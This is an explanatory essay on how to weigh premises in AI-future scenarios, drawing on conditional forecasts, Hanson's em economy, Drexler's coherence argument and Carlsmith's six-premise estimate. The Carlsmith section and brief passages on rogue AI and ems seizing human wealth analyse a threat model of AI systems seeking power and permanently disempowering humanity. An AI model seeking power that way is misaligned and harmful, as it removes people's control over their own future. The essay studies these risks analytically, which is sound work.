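# Likely premises and consequential premises in scenarios of the AI future

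## How likely a premise is, and how much depends on it

A scenario of the AI future is a connected account of how events could unfold as AI systems grow more capable. Governments and companies write scenarios to prepare for what may come, and some research groups write them to argue for a policy. Each scenario rests on *premises*, which are statements about AI or its setting that the writer takes as a starting point or relies on at a later step, such as "AI will automate AI research by 2030". A premise's *consequences* are what would follow in the world if it held, such as faster economic growth or AI systems that people can no longer control. How likely a premise is, how much would change if it held, and how well anyone can foresee those changes are three separate questions.

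Forecasts of AI's economic effects show that a premise can be likely without being the one that matters most. One such premise is that AI will advance a good deal by 2030. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and four other groups to divide their belief among slow, moderate and rapid progress. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%. Even moderate progress is ambitious, since it means AI that can do almost every freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. But Karger and colleagues traced most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy to a second premise, what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it to beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

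The second premise is that the United States and China will agree before 2029 to limit the development of the most capable AI systems. At some point before the two countries' leaders met in September 2026, forecasters on the online platform Metaculus gave this a 9% chance. The summit produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a plan for further talks, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), but neither this agreement nor the summit's results limit what AI companies may build.

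Yet a real limit could change nearly everything else. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, released in July 2026, such a deal delays superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task) from 2030 to 2040. If that is even roughly right, the deal is a *consequential premise*, a premise whose truth or falsity would greatly change the outcome in question. This doesn't depend on how likely the deal is, so it would be just as consequential at 90% as it is at 9%.

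The exact wording of a premise can greatly affect both how likely it is and how much depends on it. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 19% chance by 2030 and, on a different date, a 40% chance by 2040. Because the dates differ, the exact gap between the two figures means little. The question covers any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. A treaty that only monitors AI could leave the pace of development unchanged, so the broader premise, which is easier to satisfy, may also be the one on which less depends.

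### Putting the two numbers together

A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of an outcome on the assumption that a stated premise holds. The law of total probability connects it to an ordinary forecast:

P(outcome) = sum over premises of P(premise) × P(outcome given premise)

The sum covers a list of premises, exactly one of which will turn out to be true. The shortest such list is a premise and its denial.

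Suppose Ruth and Colin both estimate the chance that US unemployment passes 10% before 2035. The premise is that AI automates AI research by 2030. The numbers are invented.

| | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the premise holds | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of high unemployment if it holds | 20% | 65% |
| Chance of high unemployment if it fails | 5% | 5% |
| Overall chance of high unemployment | 17% | 17% |

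Ruth's total is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.17. Colin's is 0.20 × 0.65 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.17. They disagree about how likely the premise is and about what it would do, but someone who saw only the totals would conclude that they agree.

If AI does automate AI research by 2030, Ruth and Colin will clearly disagree. Ruth moves from 17% to 20% and hardly needs to change her plans, while Colin moves from 17% to 65%. The premise is more consequential for Colin, whose estimate is 60 percentage points higher if it holds than if it fails. For Ruth, the gap is 15 points. Researchers have more refined measures of how informative a premise is, but this gap is a good start. Colin expects the premise to be false, but the case where it holds accounts for 13 of his original 17 points, so he would be foolish to ignore it just because it is unlikely.

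The opposite mistake is to treat confidence in a premise as confidence in its consequences. Ruth's column shows why this is wrong. If she became completely certain that AI will automate AI research, her forecast of high unemployment would rise only to 20%, because that is how likely she thinks high unemployment is if the premise is true. Evidence about the premise alone would not change that 20%.

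*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a similar pattern in interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. The researchers largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and mathematics and eventually become autonomous AI developers. They disagreed about what would happen next, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. One participant said of self-improving AI, "I view it as an event horizon", and could not picture what lay beyond it. Such a person may have a firm view of the premise and almost none of what follows. The researchers' agreement deserves some discounting, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and looked for candidates partly among those who had already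 published on self-improving AI.

Conditional forecasts track correlation, which may differ from causation. Suppose the US and China would sign a deal to limit AI only after a terrible accident. Disasters would then be more common in scenarios with a deal than in those without one, even if the deal itself made everyone safer. A minister could misread an accurate forecast of this pattern as evidence that deals are dangerous. Someone choosing an action needs to know what would happen if they made the premise true. For this reason, FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation of a commercial forecasting tool, directs users to a different function when they control the condition.

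The other weakness of a conditional forecast is that it may never be tested. Metaculus ran two questions on when AI would be able to develop AI software, one assuming that the United States restricted computing power before 2026 and the other assuming that it did not. The forecast was July 2028 with a restriction and April 2027 without. No restriction came, so Metaculus annulled the first question, and nobody will find out whether a restriction would have been accompanied by a fifteen-month delay. This will often happen with improbable premises, including the most consequential ones.

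### Four kinds of statement

Writers on the AI future make at least four kinds of statement, often in the same document and sometimes in the same paragraph. The examples of each kind below are all about a US–China deal to limit AI, and all except the 9% figure are invented.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "There is a 9% chance of a deal before 2029." | Over many such forecasts, events happen far more or less often than the odds implied |
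| Conditional forecast | "If there is a deal, superintelligence will probably arrive after 2035." | A deal, and then superintelligence well before 2035 |
| Scenario offered as plausible | "Here is a chain of events that could end in a deal." | A step that nobody can explain |
| Recommendation | "The United States should propose a deal." | A better option, or good reason to think the attempt would do harm |

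A scenario may contain a prediction, a recommendation and an explanation, and refuting one doesn't necessarily refute the others. A deal may be unlikely and still be the right thing to propose. A chain of events can be fully explained even if nobody expects or wants it.

The AI Futures Project has published two long year-by-year scenarios that look much alike but belong in different rows. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, explained the difference on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026. *AI 2027*, from 2025, was a forecast in which the writers described, at each step, what they thought most likely to happen next. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, but it also contains forecasts. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, notes that its writers distinguish carrying out their plan, which they recommend, from the effects that follow, which they predict. Those predictions are conditional forecasts.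 The writers also give a plain forecast of whether anyone will adopt the plan, with estimates from 3 to 15 percent.

Scenarios of the third kind usually come with a disclaimer. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a British set published by the Government Office for Science to help policymakers plan, opens with "This is not a statement of policy." The Centre for Future Generations says it chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* for their plausibility and as varied starting points for planning. Neither purpose requires any of the scenarios to be likely.

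### Plausibility against probability

A *plausible* scenario is one that could happen by steps one can explain. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) similarly proposes that a scenario should have enough evidence behind it for people to consider it "occurrable". A scenario can meet either standard and still be unlikely. Although added detail makes a scenario easier to picture, it also makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. In an overview of scenario methods for AI, Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that listed 14 uncertain features of the AI future, with 47 possible values in total. These combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. The combinations are far from equally likely, and many make no sense, but a writer who fixes all 14 features has still picked one of about 15 million.

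Scenario planners have often refused to attach probabilities to their scenarios. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces this refusal to the founders of the method. Herman Kahn, who wrote scenarios of nuclear war at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, meant them as hypothetical exercises. Pierre Wack, who made scenario planning famous at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, thought managers had become addicted to statistical forecasts and wanted to wean them off. Planners feared that if each scenario had a probability, executives would prepare for the most likely one and forget the rest. Planning teams also rarely agreed on the probabilities, though they could agree on which scenarios were plausible.

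Shell's planners also had a deeper objection that applies directly to the law of total probability. The law requires a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities. Nobody can write that list for a period of decades, because some things will happen that no one has thought of yet. One can add an entry for "something else", but it is hard to estimate the probability of an outcome given "something else".

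Millett, who had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with probabilities, was not persuaded by the planners' advice to consider all scenarios equally likely. In his experience, people never do this. They drift towards the scenarios they find interesting, which tend to be the ones that fit the company's habits and hopes. Having to state odds forces them to explain their judgement, which colleagues can then challenge. Treating four scenarios as equally likely also means giving each a probability of 25%, a figure nobody has argued for.

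The planners are right that an unlikely scenario may deserve the most attention, as Colin's 13 points showed. But that is a reason to estimate consequences as well as odds. Their point about the incomplete list is harder to answer, and it gets stronger for more distant dates. Whether there will be a treaty before 2029 is a clear yes-or-no question, but forecasters may not know which questions to ask about the world of 2060.

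In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock (2020) tried to reconcile scenario planners and forecasters. Their 2021 paper, *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, responded to six commentaries. Several of the commentators doubted that the methods could be combined under deep uncertainty, where perhaps no one can calculate odds at all. RAND has since worked with Metaculus on a method that turns scenario work into forecasting questions, concentrating on what planners call critical uncertainties, which are factors both influential and hard to predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends asking conditional questions, such as how the expected pace of AI would change under different diplomatic conditions. Having forecasters estimate the odds of premises drawn from scenarios seems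 a sensible division of labour, though it covers only premises that someone has thought of.

### Reachable paths and stipulated actions

Millett also records a change in the meaning of "scenario" between Kahn and Wack. Kahn's scenarios were sequences of events leading from the present to some future. Wack, along with Ian Wilson at General Electric, used the word for alternative end states, regardless of the steps that led there. The end state may be enough for a company deciding whether its refineries could survive cheap oil, but a government that wants to bring about or avoid a particular future also needs the steps.

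A *reachable path* is a sequence of events in which each step is something one could expect a present actor to do, given its present powers and motives. This is a stricter requirement than plausibility, because a writer can explain how a president would sign a treaty without giving any reason why this president would want to. It is physically possible and technically trivial for every leading AI company to stop training new models tomorrow. But each company would lose customers to any rival that carried on, and its investors would object, so a writer whose scenario has them all stop must explain why they would.

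A *stipulated action* is one that the writer deliberately grants to an actor without arguing that the actor would take it. The clearest case is in *AI 2040*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that America is wise in it "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. So America's decision to propose a deal is a stipulated action. China's decision to accept is not, because the writers argue that an enforced tie would suit China's leaders, who share some of the American worries about AI and are losing the race. That argument may not survive a closer look at the incentives, but China's decision would still not count as stipulated.

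A writer who wants to show what would follow from a policy has to assume that somebody adopts it. Assuming further actions without saying so is a problem. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that the scenario rests on political assumptions its writers never list, such as that American leaders will have come to see AI as a race with China towards superintelligence by 2028. The same reader asked why no government in the story simply takes over the AI companies, which might well be popular with voters. The critic Séb Krier, to whom the group replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, objects to the scenario format itself. He thinks a scenario fixes some assumptions and limits the discussion to the paths it offers, and that it is not very hard to build one that favours the outcome its author prefers.

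When a scenario stipulates an action, it sets that action's probability to 100%, so everything after it is a conditional forecast. Under the law of total probability, turning this back into an ordinary forecast requires multiplying by the chance that the actor really takes the action. By the writers' own figures, that chance is at most 15% for the plan in *AI 2040*, so even a result certain to follow from the plan would gain at most 15 percentage points of probability by that route.

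## The Age of Em and Drexler's hypercapable world: granting the premise and working out the rest

*AI 2040* assumes that a government takes a certain action. A writer can also assume a technology, likely or not, and work out what the world would be like with it. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, does this for nearly every part of life, from wages and cities to religion and swearing.

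An *em* is a brain emulation, a computer model of one particular person's brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. In an interview with John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared emulating a brain to running an old program on a new computer, which doesn't require understanding the program, only making the new machine behave like the old one. Ems would require cheap computers, very detailed brain scans and models of how each type of brain cell processes signals. Hanson thought all three would probably be ready within about a century.

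Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and then applies standard results from economics, physics and other fields to one topic after another. He told Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that he tried to limit his contrariness to this one big assumption. But he also listed several smaller ones: markets are competitive and lightly regulated, ems are hard to modify beyond a few tweaks, and habits that nobody fully understands will continue, so ems will swear because people do. He makes some of these assumptions because they simplify the analysis, and he likens this to looking for lost keys under the lamppost. He also describes the em economy after it has settled down and leaves out the transition, so the book doesn't show how today's governments could become ones that let companies copy minds freely.

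### Why an unlikely premise may deserve a book

In his book, Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held. Without assuming they held, he put the figure at 5% or more, according to his later post *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, although Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes it as 10%. If the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, these figures imply a chance of about one in six (5 ÷ 30) or one in three (10 ÷ 30) that the assumptions hold. These estimates are rough because both of Hanson's numbers are minimums. He put the chance that the whole forecast would be exactly right at less than one in a thousand.

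He defended writing the book anyway, telling Horgan that the future is important enough for a hundred books about different scenarios, so any scenario with at least a 1% chance should get one. This rule depends only on how likely a scenario is, not on how consequential it is, and a broadly defined scenario will reach 1% more easily than a detailed one.

### From cheap copies to monthly growth

Hanson's central economic argument starts from the premise that an em is software, so anyone with spare hardware and permission can copy a trained worker, with all her skills and memories.

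Second, copying pushes wages down. Suppose that hardware for an em programmer rents for $1 an hour and that employers pay $50 for her work (the numbers are invented). Whoever makes another copy gains $49 an hour, so people keep making copies until the wage falls close to $1. Hanson expects almost all wages to be at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once companies have scanned 1,000 competing people and found 1,000 useful mental tweaks. A law against copying would prevent this fall in wages. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could stop the copying, but thinks this would take more surveillance than governments could easily manage.

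Third, the economy grows much faster. Today a factory can turn out machines quickly, but a new worker takes about twenty years to grow up. Once factories can make the hardware that workers run on, labour can multiply as fast as machines do. Hanson estimates that factories and machine shops now take one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity and value to the ones they contain. He also notes that farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every week to every month. He settles on a doubling time of one month, compared with about fifteen years today. At that rate, the economy would be 4,096 times larger after a year.

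| Step | Does it follow from cheap ems? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained workers are cheap to copy | Yes | Spare hardware |
| Wages fall close to the cost of hardware | Only in part | Laws that allow copying, and enough competing workers and employers |
| The economy doubles every month | No | Materials, energy, land and permits that keep up with the factories |
| Humans live comfortably on their investments | No | Ems who respect human property for the whole era |

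The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, objected most strongly to the third step. Caplan (2016) argued that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, including zoning rules, scarce natural resources and any crucial task that ems did badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's annual growth rate. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Caplan's summary of his criticisms, asked him to name the bottleneck that no technological advance could double within a year.

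Neither Caplan nor Yudkowsky settles the matter, because Caplan doesn't estimate how much any bottleneck would slow growth and Yudkowsky relies on a second premise, advanced nanotechnology. Hanson's factory figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast, since it shows how fast equipment could multiply if nothing else ran short. Ten years later, the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey still disagreed about how much capable AI would speed up growth.

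### Caplan's five pages

Caplan's other main objection was about the ems themselves. Hanson says he is leaving aside the philosophy of mind, but Caplan thinks he quietly assumes that ems are as human as anyone else. Caplan estimates that only about 2% of the book concerns biological humans, although most readers would think of them, not the ems, as their descendants. Employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people, and Caplan asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Caplan wrote that if they did, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong.

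In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson had asked critics to judge whether his forecasts followed from his premises under standard theory, not whether the scenario was likely or pleasant. He thought that, by that standard, the ems' docility hardly mattered to most of the book. For instance, it makes no difference to how traffic congestion limits the size of cities, or to the savings from training one worker and copying her many times. So he challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

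In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan went almost sentence by sentence through pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 of *The Age of Em*, drawn from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. He agreed that copying whole teams would help productive firms displace others, and that few humans could compete with ems for wages. He doubted that ems would live in giant cities, since telecommuting has barely changed city sizes so far. He assumed ems would be robot-like and so identify with their owners, which led him to reject almost everything Hanson wrote about how they form "clans" of copies and see themselves. The same assumption strengthened Hanson's claims that the em economy would be more competitive and that humans could live safely on their investments.

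Caplan judged Hanson "only 80% wrong", though he admitted he didn't quite know how to score the exercise. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson counted 63% wrong from the same comments and attributed half of those errors to the robot-like assumption. By Hanson's count, a critic who accepted human-like ems but otherwise agreed with Caplan would reject about 32% of the claims.

Choosing pages at random keeps a critic from picking the weakest passages. It also gives a rough measure of how many conclusions depend on one assumption, which is hard to get by arguing about the assumption itself. But five pages are a small sample, and the claims on a single page tend to be right or wrong together. Docility matters a lot on page 304, which is mostly about identity, but hardly at all on page 216, which is mostly about cities. The sample also covered only three of the book's six parts, as Hanson noted in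 *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. And since there are no real ems to compare with the forecasts, the check could show only whether Hanson's reasoning persuaded Caplan, not whether ems will come.

In another objection, Caplan takes Hanson's premise further than Hanson did. Hanson hopes that ems won't seize human wealth, for much the same reasons that workers today don't rob retirees. But fast ems would live through millennia in one human year. Caplan supposes that each em generation has only a 0.5% chance of taking everything. If there are 100 generations in a human year and their chances are independent, the risk over the year is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, so a legal order that seems very stable to ems could still be dangerous for humans.

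Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's former blog, makes a similar argument about Hanson's assumption that ems are hard to modify. Researchers could experiment on thousands of copies of a mind and restore any they damaged from a backup. Brain science would then advance quickly, and the assumption might soon fail. Employers could keep workers permanently focused with simulated stimulants, or control their feelings of reward directly. This is a serious problem for the book because much of its detail depends on ems staying recognisably human.

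### Drexler's demand for coherence

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, asks writers to apply their premise about AI to every part of a scenario. The premise of his newsletter series *AI Prospects*, which began in 2024, is much broader than Hanson's and doesn't specify a particular kind of machine. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* starts from "implementation capacity", the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. AI speeds up every stage, and people can use the added capacity to build more of it. Drexler expects this to come from many specialised AI systems working within human organisations, with no need for a single AI that pursues its own goals.

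*Incoherent AI scenarios are a threat*, an October 2024 article in Drexler's *AI Prospects*, warns in its subtitle that incoherence "could be lethal". A scenario is incoherent in this sense if AI is powerful in one part and absent in another. For example, a story set in 2032 would be incoherent if AI designed a new virus in an afternoon while vaccine developers worked at the pace of 2020, because the writer would have applied the premise of powerful AI only to the attacker. Drexler's introduction to the series makes the same point about opportunities. Someone who studies robotics, secure software and military technology separately will miss what they make possible together.

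Drexler had applied this reasoning to rogue AI in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report, he accepts that someone will probably build a dangerous self-improving AI eventually, but hopes that by then people will have superintelligent services to detect it, plan against it and fight it. Vitalik Buterin later criticized *AI 2027* for neglecting this advantage for defenders.

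The defenders can still lose in a coherent story. They may need a regulator's approval to use a new vaccine, while the attacker needs nobody's, or the attacker may get the better tools six months earlier. Either explanation would make the story about the virus coherent. Drexler's demand rules out only a gap that the writer never explains. The order of events therefore matters a great deal, and Strange Cities' *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists it among the questions on which Drexler says little.

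#### What the premise offers to governments

Drexler assumes a good outcome and works backwards to what it would require, rather than trying to predict what will happen. "Predictions and odds are for spectators; participants weigh options," he writes. One of his main conclusions is that governments would have less reason to fight over resources if AI could increase those resources a thousandfold.

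He bases this on *logarithmic utility*, the assumption that each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. Suppose two rivals can share the thousandfold gain equally, or one of them can gamble on getting 90%. Raising its share from 50% to 90% is worth ln(1.8), or about 0.59. The thousandfold growth is worth ln(1000), or about 6.9, nearly twelve times as much. If failure would leave the country with only what it has today, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of failure is below about 8%. Drexler argues that no country can be that sure of winning an AI race, because it can't know what progress its rivals have made in secret or predict the outcome of a conflict between AI systems.

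Governments also want to be safe from each other, and a rival with 90% of the resources could be dangerous however rich everyone was. Drexler accepts this, so he adds two conditions. Rivals need ways to check on each other without revealing every secret, and they need to rapidly produce weapons that are useful only for defence. Both conditions seem much harder to achieve than abundance.

As a modest first step, Drexler suggests that analysts and planners prepare options for cooperation while official policy remains competitive, so that leaders have them ready if they change their minds. This is plausible because planners often do this kind of work. He gives much less reason to expect that leaders would choose those options. Strange Cities also finds little in his writing about where events could branch, how a hypercapable world could go badly wrong, or when people would want AI agents with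 goals of their own.

Drexler sometimes makes clear which of his conclusions need an extra premise. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, he tells readers they can ignore nanotechnology for most practical purposes, because more ordinary advances in AI would support most of the same policy options. But the breadth of his premise makes it hard to check what follows from it. On the online forum LessWrong, one commenter on *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* dismissed Drexler's overview as mostly "vague big metaphors" that explain no mechanism.

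### Working out one technology at a time

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes a more concrete kind of analysis. Epoch AI, a research group, observes that people have thought hard about how capable AI may become but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are to build. Its proposal has three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely, such as a space probe that can copy itself from local materials.
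2. State what the AI can do, for example that each AI worker matches a human remote worker and runs on one H100, a common AI chip. The number of workers, their speed and the robots they control can also vary.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would need, or what resources they would use.

This extends *exploratory engineering*, which means working out a detailed and physically possible route to a technology that nobody can build yet. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this for space travel in 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. He derived an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

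speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)

Escaping the Earth's gravity takes a speed of about 11 kilometres per second. Burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so a rocket must weigh about 12 times as much full as empty, ignoring losses on the way up. With gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre per second, the ratio would be about 60,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell which fuels might work without knowing who would build the rocket or when.

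Damon Binder's work on energy is the only public example Epoch AI could find with explicit assumptions about AI. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in weeks. That is close to Hanson's factory estimate, but his figure applies to a specified machine, so a critic can dispute a particular part or material instead of "growth" in general.

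Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by modeling something weaker, a billion AIs at the level of top human experts. If they could build advanced nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But the argument can't show that a superintelligence would fail, because smarter AIs might find a way even if the expert-level ones didn't.

Epoch AI admits that it chose its historical successes to make its point, and that a full list of failed attempts might make the record look much worse. The method is also better at showing that a technology is possible than at predicting when it will arrive, and it doesn't consider whether people will want to build it or be allowed to. Binder's solar panels might in theory double in weeks, but planning decisions could still take years, as in Caplan's point about zoning.

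### The em premise after other AI moved ahead

Hanson expected other AI to be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrived. According to the Slate Star Codex review, he had informally asked AI experts how far their fields had come toward human-level ability in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, and he concluded that human-level AI would probably take at least 400 years. The review noted that larger surveys of AI researchers gave estimates of less than 50 years.

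The assumption that ems will arrive before other forms of AGI now looks wrong. AI systems that aren't brain emulations already do a great deal of skilled work, while researchers still lack scans detailed enough to make an em, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*. The same page gives brain emulation researcher Anders Sandberg's median forecast of 2064 for when the technology will first be available.

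Hanson has argued that ems could matter even if other AI is ahead, and has raised to 80% his estimate of the chance that *The Age of Em* will be a useful guide. Old technologies often survive beside new ones, as walking has survived the car. Ems would run on the same fast hardware as other AI, and human minds may remain better at some tasks for a long time. He thinks the book would still be relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income. But he assumes that no single team will suddenly build an AI that does nearly all mental work better than everything else. The 80% is hard to defend today, because companies now sell general-purpose models that can do many kinds of work, and these may leave little for ems to do by the 2060s.

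Much of the book's economics requires only workers that are cheap to copy, whether or not they are ems. Companies can train one AI model and run many copies, start a copy for a single task and end it an hour later, or pay more for faster work. Caplan's five pages are a useful guide because ordinary AI is much closer to his robot-like worker than to Hanson's ambitious, sociable em. The claims he rejected because he expected robot-like workers, about clans, identity and making excuses, mostly fail when other AI replaces ems. Two claims he accepted, about copying productive teams and about human wages, still hold.

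Hanson's prediction that pay falls close to the cost of hardware is less secure. He expected about 1,000 competing clans to do most of the work, but if only a few companies can afford to build the best AI models, they may be able to charge far more than the models cost to run. Human wages could still fall, because a person who does the same work as an AI can't charge much more than the AI's price. People with no investments would then need help from a government, a charity or their families.

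## Carlsmith's six premises: multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, who then worked for the US funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely it is that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend will permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. Unlike Hanson, who put one probability on all his main assumptions together, Carlsmith divided the question into six premises, estimated the chance of each one if all the earlier ones hold, and multiplied the results.

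The multiplication relies on the chain rule of probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule always holds for any number of steps, so a mistake in the total must come from the list of steps or from the probabilities assigned to them.

The argument is about AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The AI must also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans succeed. "Strategic agents" is a convenient name for such systems.

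| Premise, by 2070 | Chance if the earlier premises hold | Chance that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: it is possible and affordable to build strategic agents | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty: agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
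| Damage: some agents in use seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

He doubted the premise about incentives mainly because companies might do the same work with collections of specialised systems, much as Drexler expects. On difficulty, he thought a perfectly safe agent would be very hard to build, but that an agent only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and that testing would reveal many problems before release. He expected smaller incidents to give some warning before the damage reached $1 trillion, though he also expected the less responsible developers to take risks and push others to follow. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of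 Hurricane Katrina, so he was far from sure that damage on that scale would lead to disempowerment.

Carlsmith's premises on feasibility, incentives and difficulty describe what AI will be like and whether people will want it. His figures give a 20.8% chance that all three hold. The premises on damage, disempowerment and catastrophe describe the consequences. If the first three hold, his figures give these three a similar combined chance, 24.7%.

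### When the early premises are settled

Suppose that strategic agents arrive. Feasibility goes to 100%, and the other numbers stay where they are because they already assumed it:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.079

If strategic agents arrive by 2070, Carlsmith's estimate of the risk rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. Anyone who accepts his numbers should think this rise likely, since it has a 65% chance of happening. There is a 35% chance that 2070 will come without strategic agents and the estimate will drop to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 5.1%.

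Companies now spend so much on AI agents that the incentives premise looks nearly settled too. Setting it to 100% as well gives a total of 9.9%. All the remaining doubt is then about the difficulty, damage, disempowerment and catastrophe premises, and a more capable model raises the total only if it changes one of those four estimates.

In practice, learning that strategic agents exist would probably change the later probabilities, because we would also learn when the agents arrived. Agents that arrive in the 2020s have four decades to do damage before 2070, compared with one year for agents that arrive in 2069. Carlsmith's later probabilities account for all the possible arrival dates, so an early arrival should raise some of them. Researchers could also study real agents, which might make the difficulty premise look more or less likely.

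In May 2022, Carlsmith wrote in an added note that his estimate was now above 10%. He gave no new numbers for the premises, but greater confidence in feasibility and incentives can't explain the whole change, since the original figures reach only 9.9% even if both are certain. He must have become more worried about a later premise, or about routes to catastrophe that bypass the six. He later explained that 5% had implied a chance of about 92% that humanity would be fine even if strategic agents existed, and that he expected to be more frightened than that when he was facing them. He wasn't sure that he had seen enough new evidence to justify the change, and thought he might have been wrong before.

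### Superforecasters on the same premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to estimate the probabilities of the same six premises. Carlsmith reported their May 2023 medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The medians were higher than his own estimates for feasibility (80%), incentives (90%) and difficulty (58%), and much lower for damage (25%), disempowerment (5%) and catastrophe (40%).

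| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility, incentives and difficulty all hold | 20.8% | 41.8% |
| Damage, disempowerment and catastrophe all follow, if those hold | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| Product of all six | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Compared with Carlsmith, the superforecasters thought capable AI was twice as likely and the consequences about fifty times less likely. Showing them a more capable model would do little to reduce the disagreement about consequences, because they already expected capable AI.

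The forecasters differed most from Carlsmith on disempowerment. Their low probability for catastrophe matters less, because their product would still have been only about 0.5% if they had given that premise 95%, as he did. That low probability also partly reflects a moral question, whether a future run by AI would be bad, on which forecasting skill is little help.

Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he noted that superforecasters have less of a track record on long-range questions. That is fair, but nobody else has a good record on them either.

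### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used the same method on a different question in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that companies have already deployed at scale. Each probability in their list assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

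| Step, by 2043 | Chance | Chance of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
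| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Progress since 2023 has weakened the case for some of these numbers. The 60% for algorithms reflected a view that nobody knew how to build them. That view is hard to defend for mental work now that AI agents prove open conjectures in mathematics and do a lot of professional programming.

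The 16% for running costs also looks too low. It came largely from an estimate, with a wide margin of error, that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. Matching even the lower figure would take about 100,000 H100 chips, and today's models do skilled programming with a tiny fraction of that.

Developers now seem able to skip the step of faster learning, which they don't appear to have completed. They can train a model on the experience of many copies working in parallel, so it can master a job even if it learns less from each attempt than a person would.

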